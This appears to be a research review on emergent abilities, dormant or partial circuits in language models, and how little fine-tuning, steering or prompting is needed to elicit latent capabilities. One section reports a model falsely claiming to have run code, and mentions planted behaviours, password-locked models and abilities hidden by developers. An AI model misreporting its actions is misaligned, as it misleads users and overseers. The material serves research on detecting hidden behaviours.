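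Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the researcher's choice of metric creates the apparent jump. In a summary, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI gives the example of an addition problem, where all-or-nothing scoring treats an answer that is off by one digit as just as wrong as one that is off by a billion digits.

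Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with the same probability. As that probability rises from 50% to 80%, 90% and 99%, the chance of a fully correct answer goes from 0.1% to 11%, 35% and 90%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced an apparent jump in an image model by scoring it just as strictly.

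If all-or-nothing scoring explained every jump, the argument about dormant circuits would be much weaker, because evaluators could detect an approaching ability by giving partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this explanation on two multiple-choice exams. It replaced accuracy with two other measures, the probability the model gave to the correct option and the size of the model's error. Both showed the same tipping point as accuracy.

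In Baherwani and colleagues' curves, too, the probability of the correct token stays very low for most of the run, then jumps between one checkpoint and the next. This rules out all-or-nothing scoring as the explanation for these tasks, but some of the jump could still come from steady progress in the raw scores that a model gives each token and then converts to probabilities. If only two tokens are plausible and the correct one goes from 4 points behind to 4 points ahead at a steady rate, its probability rises from 2% to 98%, with most of the increase in the middle.

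Comparing many networks of the same size gives firmer evidence. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that could do the task and one that mostly could not. The split remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure of error. As size increased, the share of networks in the successful group rose gradually. A developer who trains one model at each size can therefore see a sudden jump even though the odds of success improve smoothly.

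Zhao and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles removing part of a circuit. They made 80 copies of a pretrained language model with 500 million parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and trained the copies on news mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, some recovered and some did not, and above 20% all of them scored at least as well as guessing. The differences between copies at 10% came entirely from the random weights, so one unsuccessful fine-tuning run is weak evidence of what a second would achieve. However, the copies mainly had to relearn the answer format, and a model that has learned the answers but cannot give them in the right format is closer to having a suppressed ability than to lacking one.

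### Parts that joined gradually

Some circuits are completed gradually. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) examines how the 70-million-parameter Pythia model predicts common three-token sequences in German. In the finished model, neurons in later layers recognise the start of such a sequence and predict its end, but they rely on a neuron in an earlier layer that detects German text.

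Both parts formed suddenly, at around the tenth checkpoint. At first they worked independently, and disabling the German neuron barely changed the model's error on the sequences. The model slowly came to depend on the neuron over the rest of training, until disabling it more than doubled that error. Yet joining the parts hardly improved performance. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the connection reduces interference from text in other languages, but they regard the reason as unresolved. They selected sequences for which the German neuron mattered, so the pattern may not hold for German sequences in general.

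This case supports the idea that parts of a circuit first arise because each is useful on its own. It also shows that a finished model can depend on a part it didn't need when the ability appeared. For a while, the model predicted these sequences without the German neuron, although disabling the neuron at the end of training would suggest that the model never could have.

The same model provides some evidence about how long spare parts last. At some point in training, 229 of its neurons could distinguish German from English well, but most had no noticeable effect on its predictions. Many lost the ability within about five checkpoints of gaining it. The neuron with the largest effect on predictions kept improving until about the 30th checkpoint.

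## Inside networks before and after fine-tuning

A base model and its fine-tuned version usually have the same architecture, so researchers can compare them part by part. Most of their methods work on activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a particular text.

- Ablation disables a component to find out what the network can no longer do. Occasionally it has the opposite effect and brings an ability back, which suggests that the component was blocking it.
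- Patching copies a component's activations from one model into another while both process the same text, much as Baherwani and colleagues did between checkpoints.
- Probing trains a simple classifier to read a piece of information from the activations.
- Steering adds a fixed pattern of numbers, called a direction, to the activations while the model is writing, to see how its behaviour changes.
- Sparse-feature methods train a second network to describe the activations as combinations of a few "features" from a dictionary of thousands, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses a version called a crosscoder, which gives a base model and its tuned version a shared dictionary.

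### A thin wrapper over an old ability

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2024), Jain, Kirk and colleagues worked with small networks whose abilities they controlled. They trained one to count letters in a string, almost always the letter "a", and then fine-tuned it to count "b" instead. In one version of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so the network could get the right answer by counting the "a"s and adding one.

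After this fine-tuning, the network did badly when asked to count "a". But removing 5 to 15 neurons largely restored its old ability and damaged the new one. Jain and colleagues call the small added part a wrapper. The original counting circuit was still there, and fine-tuning had mainly changed what the network did with its result. This was clearest when fine-tuning adjusted the weights in small steps, and the original count was harder to recover when the steps were ten times larger.

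Further training also restored the old ability. This took about 3,000 steps for networks that had learned the shortcut, and 100 to 1,000 steps for those that had been trained more often to count "b" before fine-tuning. A control network that had never learned to count "a" needed 4,500 steps, and learned the task only with the larger adjustments.

The researchers repeated the test with language models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The table compares one of these models with a control that had not been trained on any stories with twists before this last stage.

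| Model | Stories with a twist at the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then learned to avoid them | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Had not learned twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The two models had the same initial score, but one was much closer to having the ability. A second fine-tuned model that also started at 12% reached 44% after 30 steps and 81% after 300. This supports the claim that behavioural tests can miss such differences. However, these models had once had the whole ability, so the experiment is about suppression and doesn't show that a model with only part of a circuit would learn as quickly.

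### The same circuit, working better

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. They gave it descriptions of what was in seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and asked what one box contained. Llama-7B answered 66% of the questions correctly, where guessing would get about 14%. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82%, although their fine-tuning data had nothing to do with boxes.

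To find the circuit responsible, the researchers replaced the activations passing between particular components with activations from a scrambled problem, and kept the connections whose replacement hurt performance most. This left 72 attention heads. Some locate the right object in the text, others pass that position on, and a last group fetches the word there. When they replaced the output of every other head with its average, these 72 heads still scored 66%.

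The same 72 heads scored 72% and 73% in the two arithmetic-tuned models, nearly nine-tenths of those models' full performance. Random sets of heads scored about 1%. When Prakash and colleagues traced the tuned models' circuits from scratch, they found 175 heads in each, including most of the original 72. The additional heads did the same jobs as the original ones.

They also patched activations from the tuned models into Llama-7B. Replacing just the output of the fetching heads raised Llama-7B's performance to the tuned models' level. But that output already contains the object's name, so the patch supplies much of the answer.

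Llama-7B could already do the task two times out of three, so its circuit was complete but unreliable. The roughly 100 additional heads are more relevant to dormant circuits. Some of them may already have been close to performing these functions in the base model, or fine-tuning may have repurposed them from other functions.

### A direction that works only after fine-tuning

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found what may be a dormant part of a base model. They studied backtracking, in which a model stops partway through a solution, often with the word "Wait", and tries another approach. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which backtracks often, by fine-tuning the base model Llama-3.1-8B on solutions written by a larger reasoning model.

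The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers generated solutions to 300 problems with the reasoning model, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked.
2. They ran the same solutions through the base model and recorded its activations in layer 10 of 32, about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. This is usually the beginning of the preceding sentence.
3. They averaged these activations and subtracted the average for the solutions in general. The difference is the backtracking direction.
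4. They added this direction to each model's activations while it solved problems, and counted how often it wrote "wait" or "hmm".

The direction from the base model made the reasoning model backtrack much more often, and it worked about as well as a direction calculated from the reasoning model's own activations. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Neither made the base model backtrack.

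Ward and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the direction simply makes the word "wait" more likely. They checked which words the direction promotes by itself, and "wait" was not among them. Directions for other stages of a solution, such as setting up the problem, had much less effect. Random noise did noticeably increase the use of "Wait", as one might expect if the reasoning model's circuit was already complete.

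Adding this signal triggered backtracking in the reasoning model but not in the base model, so fine-tuning must have changed how the network responds to it. If the base model had contained a complete backtracking circuit that lacked only this signal, adding it should have started the circuit, much as a password unlocks a password-locked model. The base model seems to have been like a network with a previous-token head and no induction head, in that it recorded useful information that nothing used for backtracking.

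Other explanations are possible. The base model may have had the whole circuit, with something after layer 10 blocking it. A stronger signal at layer 10 would not necessarily get past that block. The researchers also counted only two words, so they would have missed it if the base model reconsidered its answer using other words.

The direction may also represent something ordinary. The base model was processing text that the reasoning model had written, and any good text predictor might register that a passage sounds doubtful. The direction was active through much of the text, often with no backtracking afterwards, and some backtracking occurred without it. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that act together. An ordinary signal could still be part of the circuit, since parts of a circuit may first arise for another purpose. But it would be weak evidence of how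 close the base model was to backtracking, because almost any competent language model would have it.

Ward and colleagues compared finished models, so their results don't show whether the direction made backtracking faster to learn. A better test would be to remove the direction from the base model before fine-tuning and see whether backtracking then takes longer to learn.

### What fine-tuning added

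*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) later identified components that fine-tuning added in a different pair of models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The study concentrated on the MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. It described the changes to these layers with about 229,000 sparse features and traced hesitation to 5,600 of them. Most of these promote words such as "wait", while about 800 respond only to the formatting of the prompt.

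Removing the 5,600 features reduced the use of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens. The researchers also built a hybrid from the base model's MLP layers and the reasoning model's other components, and added the features to it.

| Features added to the hybrid | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Formatting features only | 0.2 |
| Hesitation-word features only | 1.5 |
| Both | 5.5 |

Neither group does much without the other, so the two form a circuit. The hesitation-word features also depend mostly on information that the base model's components already compute, and very little on other added features. Both results fit Ward's account, but the hybrid kept the fine-tuned attention layers, which may contain other parts that the base model was missing.

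Completing this circuit changed how the model writes more than what it can solve. Removing the added features cut the length of responses by more than half, yet accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the other. The features seem to trigger hesitation without checking anything. In one example, the model correctly worked out that the answer was 70 and then wrote "Wait", but the 70 had no noticeable influence on that word. The change also took a lot of training, since DeepSeek fine-tuned this model on 800,000 examples.

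In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) steered base models with 5 to 15 directions, each meant to produce one kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result. They used the fine-tuned model, running alongside, to determine when to apply each direction. They then measured how much of the accuracy gap between the base and fine-tuned models the steering closed on three sets of mathematics problems.

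The results depended on how developers had trained the reasoning model. Steering closed about 76% of the gap on average for models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and 11% for distilled models, which had learned to imitate a stronger model's solutions. Two of the models started from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. Steering closed 49% to 94% of the gap to its reinforcement-learning version, depending on the problems, and 13% to 32% of the gap to its distilled version.

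For Ward's pair of models, the figures were −3%, 1% and −6%. Even with help on timing, the base model could not do what its fine-tuned version did, which is further evidence against simple suppression. However, Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that they may have failed to find good directions.

The reinforcement-learning results suggest that those base models could already perform most of the steps but lacked whatever determines when to use them, which could count as a missing part. This description is rough because the researchers trained the steering directions to reproduce the fine-tuned model's next word, so steering may also have taught the base model something. Comparisons of pass@k address the same question using the models' outputs.

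### Thirteen features that rise from near zero

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 58 steps, about one pass through 7,500 mathematics problems, using a program that rewarded correct final answers. They used a dictionary of 24,576 sparse features to track the model's layer 16 activations across 29 checkpoints.

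Thirteen features had scores near zero in the early checkpoints and rose steadily. Four were easy to interpret. One responds to the phrase that announces the final answer, one to the start of a step-by-step plan, one to the words "we can write" before an equation, and one to verbs such as "test" and "start". The researchers conclude that training built new reasoning behaviours from scratch, because these features were barely active early on.

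The behaviours can hardly have been new. Before this training, the model already solved 65% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard benchmark, which would have been difficult without writing equations or giving final answers. However, a particular internal representation of these behaviours may be new.

Even that is uncertain, partly because of how the score is calculated. The score is the feature's share of all activation on a chosen set of reasoning words, reduced if the feature responds to only some kinds of those words, minus its share on all other words. A feature with 0.2% of the activation on both sets scores zero at best, even though it is active on both. A rising score can therefore mean that an existing feature has become more selective.

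The researchers also trained the dictionary only on the final checkpoint, so it could miss information that the base model represented along a somewhat different direction. Large dictionaries are also unstable. Venhoff and colleagues cite earlier work in which only about 30% of a large dictionary's features matched after researchers retrained it from a different random start. The figure was 93% for one of Venhoff and colleagues' own dictionaries, which had 15 features.

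Even if all 13 features were new, they could be the last parts of circuits whose other parts the base model already had. Hu and colleagues point out that their features show where fine-tuning changed the computation, but not whether the information behind it was new. Ward's direction is an old input to a behaviour, and the 13 features may be new components that respond to old inputs, so both findings are compatible with partial circuits. To show that training built a circuit from scratch, researchers would have to trace the new features' inputs and find that those were new as well.

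### Information that a network may not use

A probe can find information that the network never uses. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the activations of four language models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, reveal three things about a request that a person might make to an assistant: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, as booking a flight does.

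Probes got all three right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests, before the models had generated any text. When asked to classify the same requests, the models got all three right only 54% to 69% of the time. Choo and colleagues call this pattern "structured but silent".

The comparison favours the probes, which learned from 1,600 labelled requests while the models saw four examples, so it is weaker evidence of dormant parts than it appears. Much of the information is also in the wording, since a classifier that only counted words and word pairs got 83%. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes fell to 58–62% and the text-only classifiers to 36–39%. The activations therefore contain something beyond surface wording, but less than the headline figures suggest. Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use this information when they choose tools.

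Probe results can be badly misleading, as the parity task shows. Someone could train a probe to read the second, fifth and ninth digits from a network that has learned nothing, because the digits are in the network's input. The probe would have learned to select those digits, but the network would still be unable to do so.

Jain and colleagues define a network as having a capability if a simple readout from any layer gives the right answers, even if the network doesn't use them. Their main conclusion has stronger support than this definition requires, because removing a few neurons made the network itself give the right answers again.

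Steering is also stronger evidence than probing, because it changes what a model does. But Ward's direction changed behaviour only in the reasoning model. In the base model, it is just information that researchers can extract. This is a problem for the idea of dormant circuits, because without further training, researchers can't distinguish a dormant part from information that will never be useful for the behaviour.

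### What each method can identify

| Method | State it can identify | Result that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Suppressed | Disabling a few components restores the ability |
| Ablation, on a model that sometimes succeeds | Rarely sampled | A complete circuit accounts for the successes |
| Patching from a fine-tuned model | Partial, tentatively | A few components restore the ability without carrying the answer |
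| Probing | None by itself | It can only suggest information to investigate |
| Steering | Suppressed | The base model shows the ability when steered |
| Steering both models | Partial, tentatively | A direction from the base model works only in the fine-tuned one |
| Sparse features | None by itself | They can only suggest parts to investigate |

No method in the table can establish that an ability is absent, because a search may miss an ability that is there. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compared ways of finding the features behind behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into ten models. Its new method found them in all ten, but three older set-ups missed them in four, five and six models, even though the behaviours were known to exist.

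Both ways of identifying a partial circuit require a fine-tuned model that already has the ability. An evaluator with only the base model would have to fine-tune it first, and the amount of training needed would then be more direct evidence of how close the base model was to having the ability than anything found by inspecting it.

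## How little training is enough to raise performance

A model that gains an ability after very little training probably had most of the mechanism already. But "little" can mean few changed weights, little information in the data, or few training steps, and the same training can be small by one of these measures and large by another.

### Training a handful of parameters

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, and nearly all of them are weights. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues fine-tuned only a few randomly chosen parameters in language models. They measured how far this raised performance from the pretrained model's level toward that of a fully fine-tuned version. If the pretrained model scores 40% and the fully fine-tuned one 80%, for example, a score of 60% closes half the gap.

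Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. In a model with eight billion parameters, 10,000 is about one in every 800,000. The pattern held across task formats, subject areas, model families and model sizes, and also in reasoning models.

If training almost any small set of parameters raises performance, the circuit was probably already complete, since 100 parameters drawn at random from billions are unlikely to include those that would supply a missing part. This reasoning is weaker for the rest of the performance gap, which takes far more parameters to close and could involve something new.

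In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained even fewer parameters. They brought a version of Qwen2.5 with eight billion parameters to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level math word problems, by adjusting only 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes at 16 bits each.

TinyLoRA, the method of Morris and colleagues, builds on LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. LoRA represents the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the thinnest possible pair still has 8,192 trainable numbers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that TinyLoRA needs fewer because it fixes a few random patterns of change in advance and trains only the strength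 of each. Each trained number therefore changes a whole table of weights at once.

The model could probably have achieved much of the 91% without this training. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) reports about 80% on the same benchmark for a smaller Qwen2.5 model, with three billion parameters, before any such training. Morris and colleagues got their results only with reinforcement learning. Training the model to imitate example answers required updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. Reinforcement learning can reward only correct answers that the model already sometimes produces, so the 13 numbers probably made those answers more frequent.

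A network may have been missing part of the circuit even if a tiny update was enough to raise its performance. In the 20-digit parity example, identifying the last two relevant digits takes only about 7 bits, which would fit in a single 16-bit parameter. Changing only a few parameters can also require long training, since it can take many examples to find the right values for them.

### Comparing models that look alike

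A parameter count is hard to interpret without a comparison. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, compared the effects of training the same small fraction of an adapter on different behaviours or in different models. They usually trained for 100 steps on blatant examples of a behaviour, then compared the result with training the whole adapter.

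One of the models Kane and colleagues studied, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code when it has no means of doing so. Their test prompts didn't reveal this, but a large automated search by other researchers had found prompts that did. That search found no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of the adapter had 64% of the effect that training the whole adapter had on false claims about running code, and 0% of the effect on the other two behaviours.

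A similar difference appeared between models. Gemma3-27b-it tends to express apparent distress in long conversations, and training 15% to 25% of an adapter was enough to make it do so openly. Two other models without this tendency could not match their full-adapter results at those fractions.

The difference disappeared when the researchers trained too few parameters, because no model learned anything, and when they trained the whole adapter, because every model learned. Success after ordinary fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of how close a model was to having the ability beforehand, and researchers need to limit the training to see the difference.

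Some of the comparisons have another possible explanation. Developers usually train their models not to recommend drugs or abuse users, so Qwen's earlier training may have made those two behaviours harder to learn than ones it simply lacked. Gemma's results are less open to this objection, because Gemma needed fewer parameters to learn distress than to learn to answer English questions in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence, neither of which developers train against.

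Kane and colleagues also distinguished models with planted behaviours from models without them. But all these experiments concern how readily a model does something it can already do. The equivalent test for partial circuits would be to compare a model that has most of a circuit with one that has none of it, and look for a fraction of the parameters where training only that fraction is enough for the first model to learn but not the second.

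### Counting the bits a model absorbs

Excess description length, or EDL, measures how much a model learns from its data rather than how many of its parameters change. It uses the model's loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. A loss of 4 bits means the model gave the correct answer a probability of 1 in 16, and a loss of 0.1 bits means it gave a probability of about 93%.

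Donoway and colleagues define the EDL of fine-tuning on *n* examples as

EDL = (ℓ₁ − *L*) + (ℓ₂ − *L*) + … + (ℓₙ − *L*)

where ℓ₁ is the loss on the first example just before the model trains on it, ℓ₂ is the loss on the second example just before the model trains on that one, and so on. *L* is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The sum adds up how much worse the model was along the way than it was at the end.

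Two models can both start with a loss of 4 bits per example and end at 0.1, yet have very different EDLs. Suppose the first has losses of 4, 1 and 0.2 on its first three examples and 0.1 on every later one. Its EDL is 3.9 + 0.9 + 0.1, or about 5 bits. The second model's loss falls in a straight line over 10,000 examples, averaging 1.95 bits above its final value, so its EDL is about 19,500 bits. Tests before and after training would give identical results for the two models.

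The name comes from data compression. Suppose two people have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only one has the answers. She sends the answers one at a time, using the model's predictions to shorten each message, and both train their copies on each answer before the next one is sent. The total length of her messages is the sum of the model's losses. EDL is the part of that total that made the model better at predicting new answers. If the answers are random, the messages are long but the model learns nothing it can reuse, so the EDL is about zero.

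A single example can be enough to bring out an ability that a model already has. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If a model can answer in eight ways and assigns them equal probability, one example that shows the intended way supplies the 3 bits of information needed to identify it for every later question.

### Elicitation, teaching and what lies between

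*Bits That Count* (2026) used EDL to compare elicitation with teaching on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. A few bits from a single example often produced much of the best performance the model could reach.

Donoway and colleagues preview these experiments, which used Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and a model trained on simple stories, with between one billion and 14 billion parameters. In the most relevant experiment, they first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then measured how much information it needed to learn the target task. The earlier training reduced that amount by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is good evidence that EDL depends on what a model has already learned, and not only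 on how hard the task is. But the model had already learned the whole skill in a different form, so it had little left to learn.

The preview also estimates how many bits training can store in each trainable parameter before performance suffers. The limit is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and above 1 bit for teaching. At these limits, the 5 bits in the first example above would need roughly 50 to 500 parameters, and the 19,500 bits in the second would need no more than about 20,000. The second model absorbs about 4,000 times as much information but needs at most a few hundred times as many parameters, so comparing parameter counts understates the difference between elicitation and teaching.

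Training a partial circuit would probably share features of both teaching and elicitation. Donoway and colleagues describe a simplified ability with several components, where each training example teaches one component chosen at random. If a model starts with none of ten components, the EDL per example rises with dataset size, peaks at about 18 examples and then falls. They treat the initial rise as a sign of teaching, because in elicitation the EDL per example falls from the start.

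Applying their equations to a model that already has seven of the ten components gives a curve that has the same shape and peaks at the same point, but is only three-tenths as high. The shape would suggest that training taught the ability, but the small total would make the ability look closer to an elicited one. Starting with seven components saves proportionally fewer examples than bits, because covering all ten takes about 29 random examples on average and covering the three missing ones still takes about 18.

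Each component of this simplified ability improves the model's answers to some questions, but the parity task gives no such partial credit. A guessing network has a loss of 1 bit per example, so if it guesses through 50,000 fresh examples and then gets everything right, its EDL is 50,000 bits, even though about 14 bits would identify the five digits it needed. If training instead repeats the same 100 examples, the EDL is at most about 100 bits however long the network takes, because only the first pass counts. EDL is therefore useful for comparing models that receive the same training, as Donoway and colleagues recommend, but a single figure does not show how much of a circuit was already in place.

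Learning the required answer format also adds to the total, so Donoway and colleagues suggest scoring only the words that contain the answer. Their theory covers only training on example answers, so it does not yet apply to reinforcement learning, which Morris and colleagues used.

### Facts that a model half knows

The number of passes through the training data is a more direct measure of how quickly a model learns. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) used it to study 800 medical terms and their catalogue codes, such as HP:0001251 for "ataxia". Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the right code for 2.8% of the terms when it always chose its most likely next token.

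The researchers then sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of that fact if at least one answer was right. Each pass of fine-tuning presented every fact in five different wordings.

| Right answers in 50 samples before training | Average passes until learned | Share known after 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 | 69.7% |
| At least one | 2.9 | 98.4% |

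Among the facts with latent knowledge, those the model got right in at least 10% of samples took an average of 1.0 passes to learn, and the others took 3.4. Latent knowledge remained the strongest predictor after the researchers accounted for how often the terms and codes appear in medical literature and databases. It multiplied the rate of learning by about 2.6, averaged over the training period.

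A model that occasionally produces the right code already has the ability but rarely samples it, so this experiment doesn't test partial circuits directly. The group with no right answers probably includes different levels of knowledge. Zero successes in 50 samples is compatible with a true success rate as high as 6%, and a model that knows most of a code but always gets one digit wrong would be grouped with one that knows none of it. Scoring the codes digit by digit might show whether partly known codes are also quicker to learn.

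The model learned most of the facts that showed no sign of latent knowledge, and these needed only about four times as many passes as the others. For facts like these, latent knowledge makes fine-tuning succeed modestly sooner.

Training also did little for facts outside the training data. In a second experiment, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 gene-related terms and tested it on 379 others that it had got wrong before. After training, it gave the right code for only 5.8% of the 379, and more often for terms it had latent knowledge of. Most codes are arbitrary, so the model can infer little about one from the others. A completed circuit for a skill should help with questions the model has never seen, so results on facts are only a limited guide to how training affects skills.

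### Random changes to the weights

Gan and Isola found that slight random changes to a pretrained model's weights often improve its score on a particular task. On some tasks, most of the changes helped, though the comparison with evolution had suggested that most would do harm.

Solution density is the share of small random weight changes that raise a model's score by at least a chosen margin. To measure it, researchers add a small random number to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.001, and test the altered model. They repeat this many times, starting from the original model each time. If 30 of 1,000 altered models gain at least five percentage points, the solution density for that margin is 3%.

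In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, solution density increased steadily with size. The altered models were specialists, so a change that helped with one task often hurt performance on others. Gan and Isola conclude that large pretrained models sit in a "thicket" of nearby task experts.

They turned this finding into a training method called RandOpt:

1. Make up to 5,000 copies of the model and change each copy's weights at random.
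2. Score every copy on a small set of problems from the task.
3. Keep the best copies, usually 50.
4. Give each new problem to all of the kept copies and use the most common answer.

No copy learns anything from the problems. Choosing the best of 5,000 copies supplies at most about 12 bits of information, so most of a successful copy's ability must have come from pretraining. RandOpt nevertheless matched or beat standard reinforcement-learning methods in most of Gan and Isola's comparisons, although this result depended heavily on the vote. RandOpt did not improve a GPT-2 model with about 0.1 billion parameters, and it achieved almost nothing with untrained models.

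With RandOpt, a Qwen2.5 model with three billion parameters reached 86.7% on GSM8K, but some of the gain was superficial. Problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format accounted for 19.0 percentage points, and problems it had got wrong accounted for another 12.3. Noise can also restore abilities that developers have trained a model to hide, but Gan and Isola found large gains in an OLMo model whose public training data include no such training.

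### Gains without changing the weights

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains and then tested which parts of the method were necessary. Changing the weights in a single layer produced much of the improvement. They then left all the weights unchanged and modified only the output.

Dufour and colleagues added a random number to the model's raw score for each token and kept these numbers fixed for every step and every problem. One version of the model might therefore be slightly more likely to write "so" and less likely to write "hence". As in RandOpt, they made many versions, kept the 50 that did best on sample problems and took a vote among their answers.

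The table gives their accuracy for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The last column is for a simpler method, which takes the most common of 50 ordinary sampled answers and doesn't select versions.

| Task | Original model | Random weight changes | Random output changes | Sampling and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (number puzzles) | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
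| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 38.0% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% |
| USPTO (chemistry) | 28.6% | 42.6% | 42.7% | 36.3% |

The output changes did about as well as the weight changes, even though their search was only a fifth as large. With equally large searches, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each did better in three of the remaining six. Part of the chemistry gain came from the versions with altered outputs choosing the most common type of reaction more often, so that result is less impressive than it looks. On weaker models, selection mattered more, and sampling and voting alone did noticeably worse.

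Changing the output scores leaves the inside of the network as it was, so it cannot supply a missing component. It can only change which words the model writes, and therefore what text the model reads at the next step. The improvements must come mainly from circuits that were already complete but did not reliably lead to a correct answer. Dufour and colleagues do not rule out useful variation near the pretrained weights, but the gains from RandOpt are no longer good evidence for it.

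This weakens the comparison between RandOpt and hidden genetic variation. In the Hsp90 experiments, the flies already had their variants before the disturbance, whereas RandOpt uses new random numbers, which correspond to fresh mutations. Anything stored would have to be in how the pretrained network responds to those numbers. Even that resemblance is doubtful if altering the network's final scores works just as well.

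Gan and Isola compare pretraining to the Baldwin effect, the idea that evolution tends to produce animals that can learn useful behaviour quickly during their lives. Pretraining might likewise produce networks that adapt easily. This explanation does not require partial circuits, and Dufour and colleagues' reply does not refute it, because pretrained models still improve after little training, whatever the reason.

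### Two tokens and no training

Some large improvements need no search over altered models either. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let the model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the first token was a full stop followed by a blank line, and the second was "Okay". For Qwen3-14B, the tokens were "Alright" and a comma.

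With this opening, Olmo's single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%. A version of the same base model trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. Qwen's accuracy rose from 72% to 87%, about the same as its reinforcement-trained version. The opening did not help Qwen with programming.

Wang and colleagues chose the cues without looking at any correct answers. They listed 20 openings that the base model was already fairly likely to write, sampled 16 answers to each of 30 problems with each opening, and picked the opening whose answers agreed with each other most often. Longer answers don't explain the gain. The "Okay" cue made Olmo's answers about 40% longer, but other openings made them twice as long again and lowered accuracy. The cue also still helped when the researchers cut all answers to the same length.

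Reinforcement learning had made the models more likely to open with the same cues, raising the probability of Olmo's from 14% to 65% and of Qwen's from 4% to 58%. The trained and untrained models differed most in their first two tokens and made similar predictions after that when given the same text. In these tests, both base models had a suppressed ability that a short cue could activate.

Every estimate of how much training an ability needs depends on the starting score. Olmo scored 75% after reinforcement learning, which is a large gain over a starting score of 42% but no measurable gain over one of 78%. Prompts that contain no correct information can also raise the starting score. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, showing base models a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between giving no examples and giving many with correct labels.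 The conditions were fairly easy, and the post warns that related methods do significantly worse in more realistic ones.

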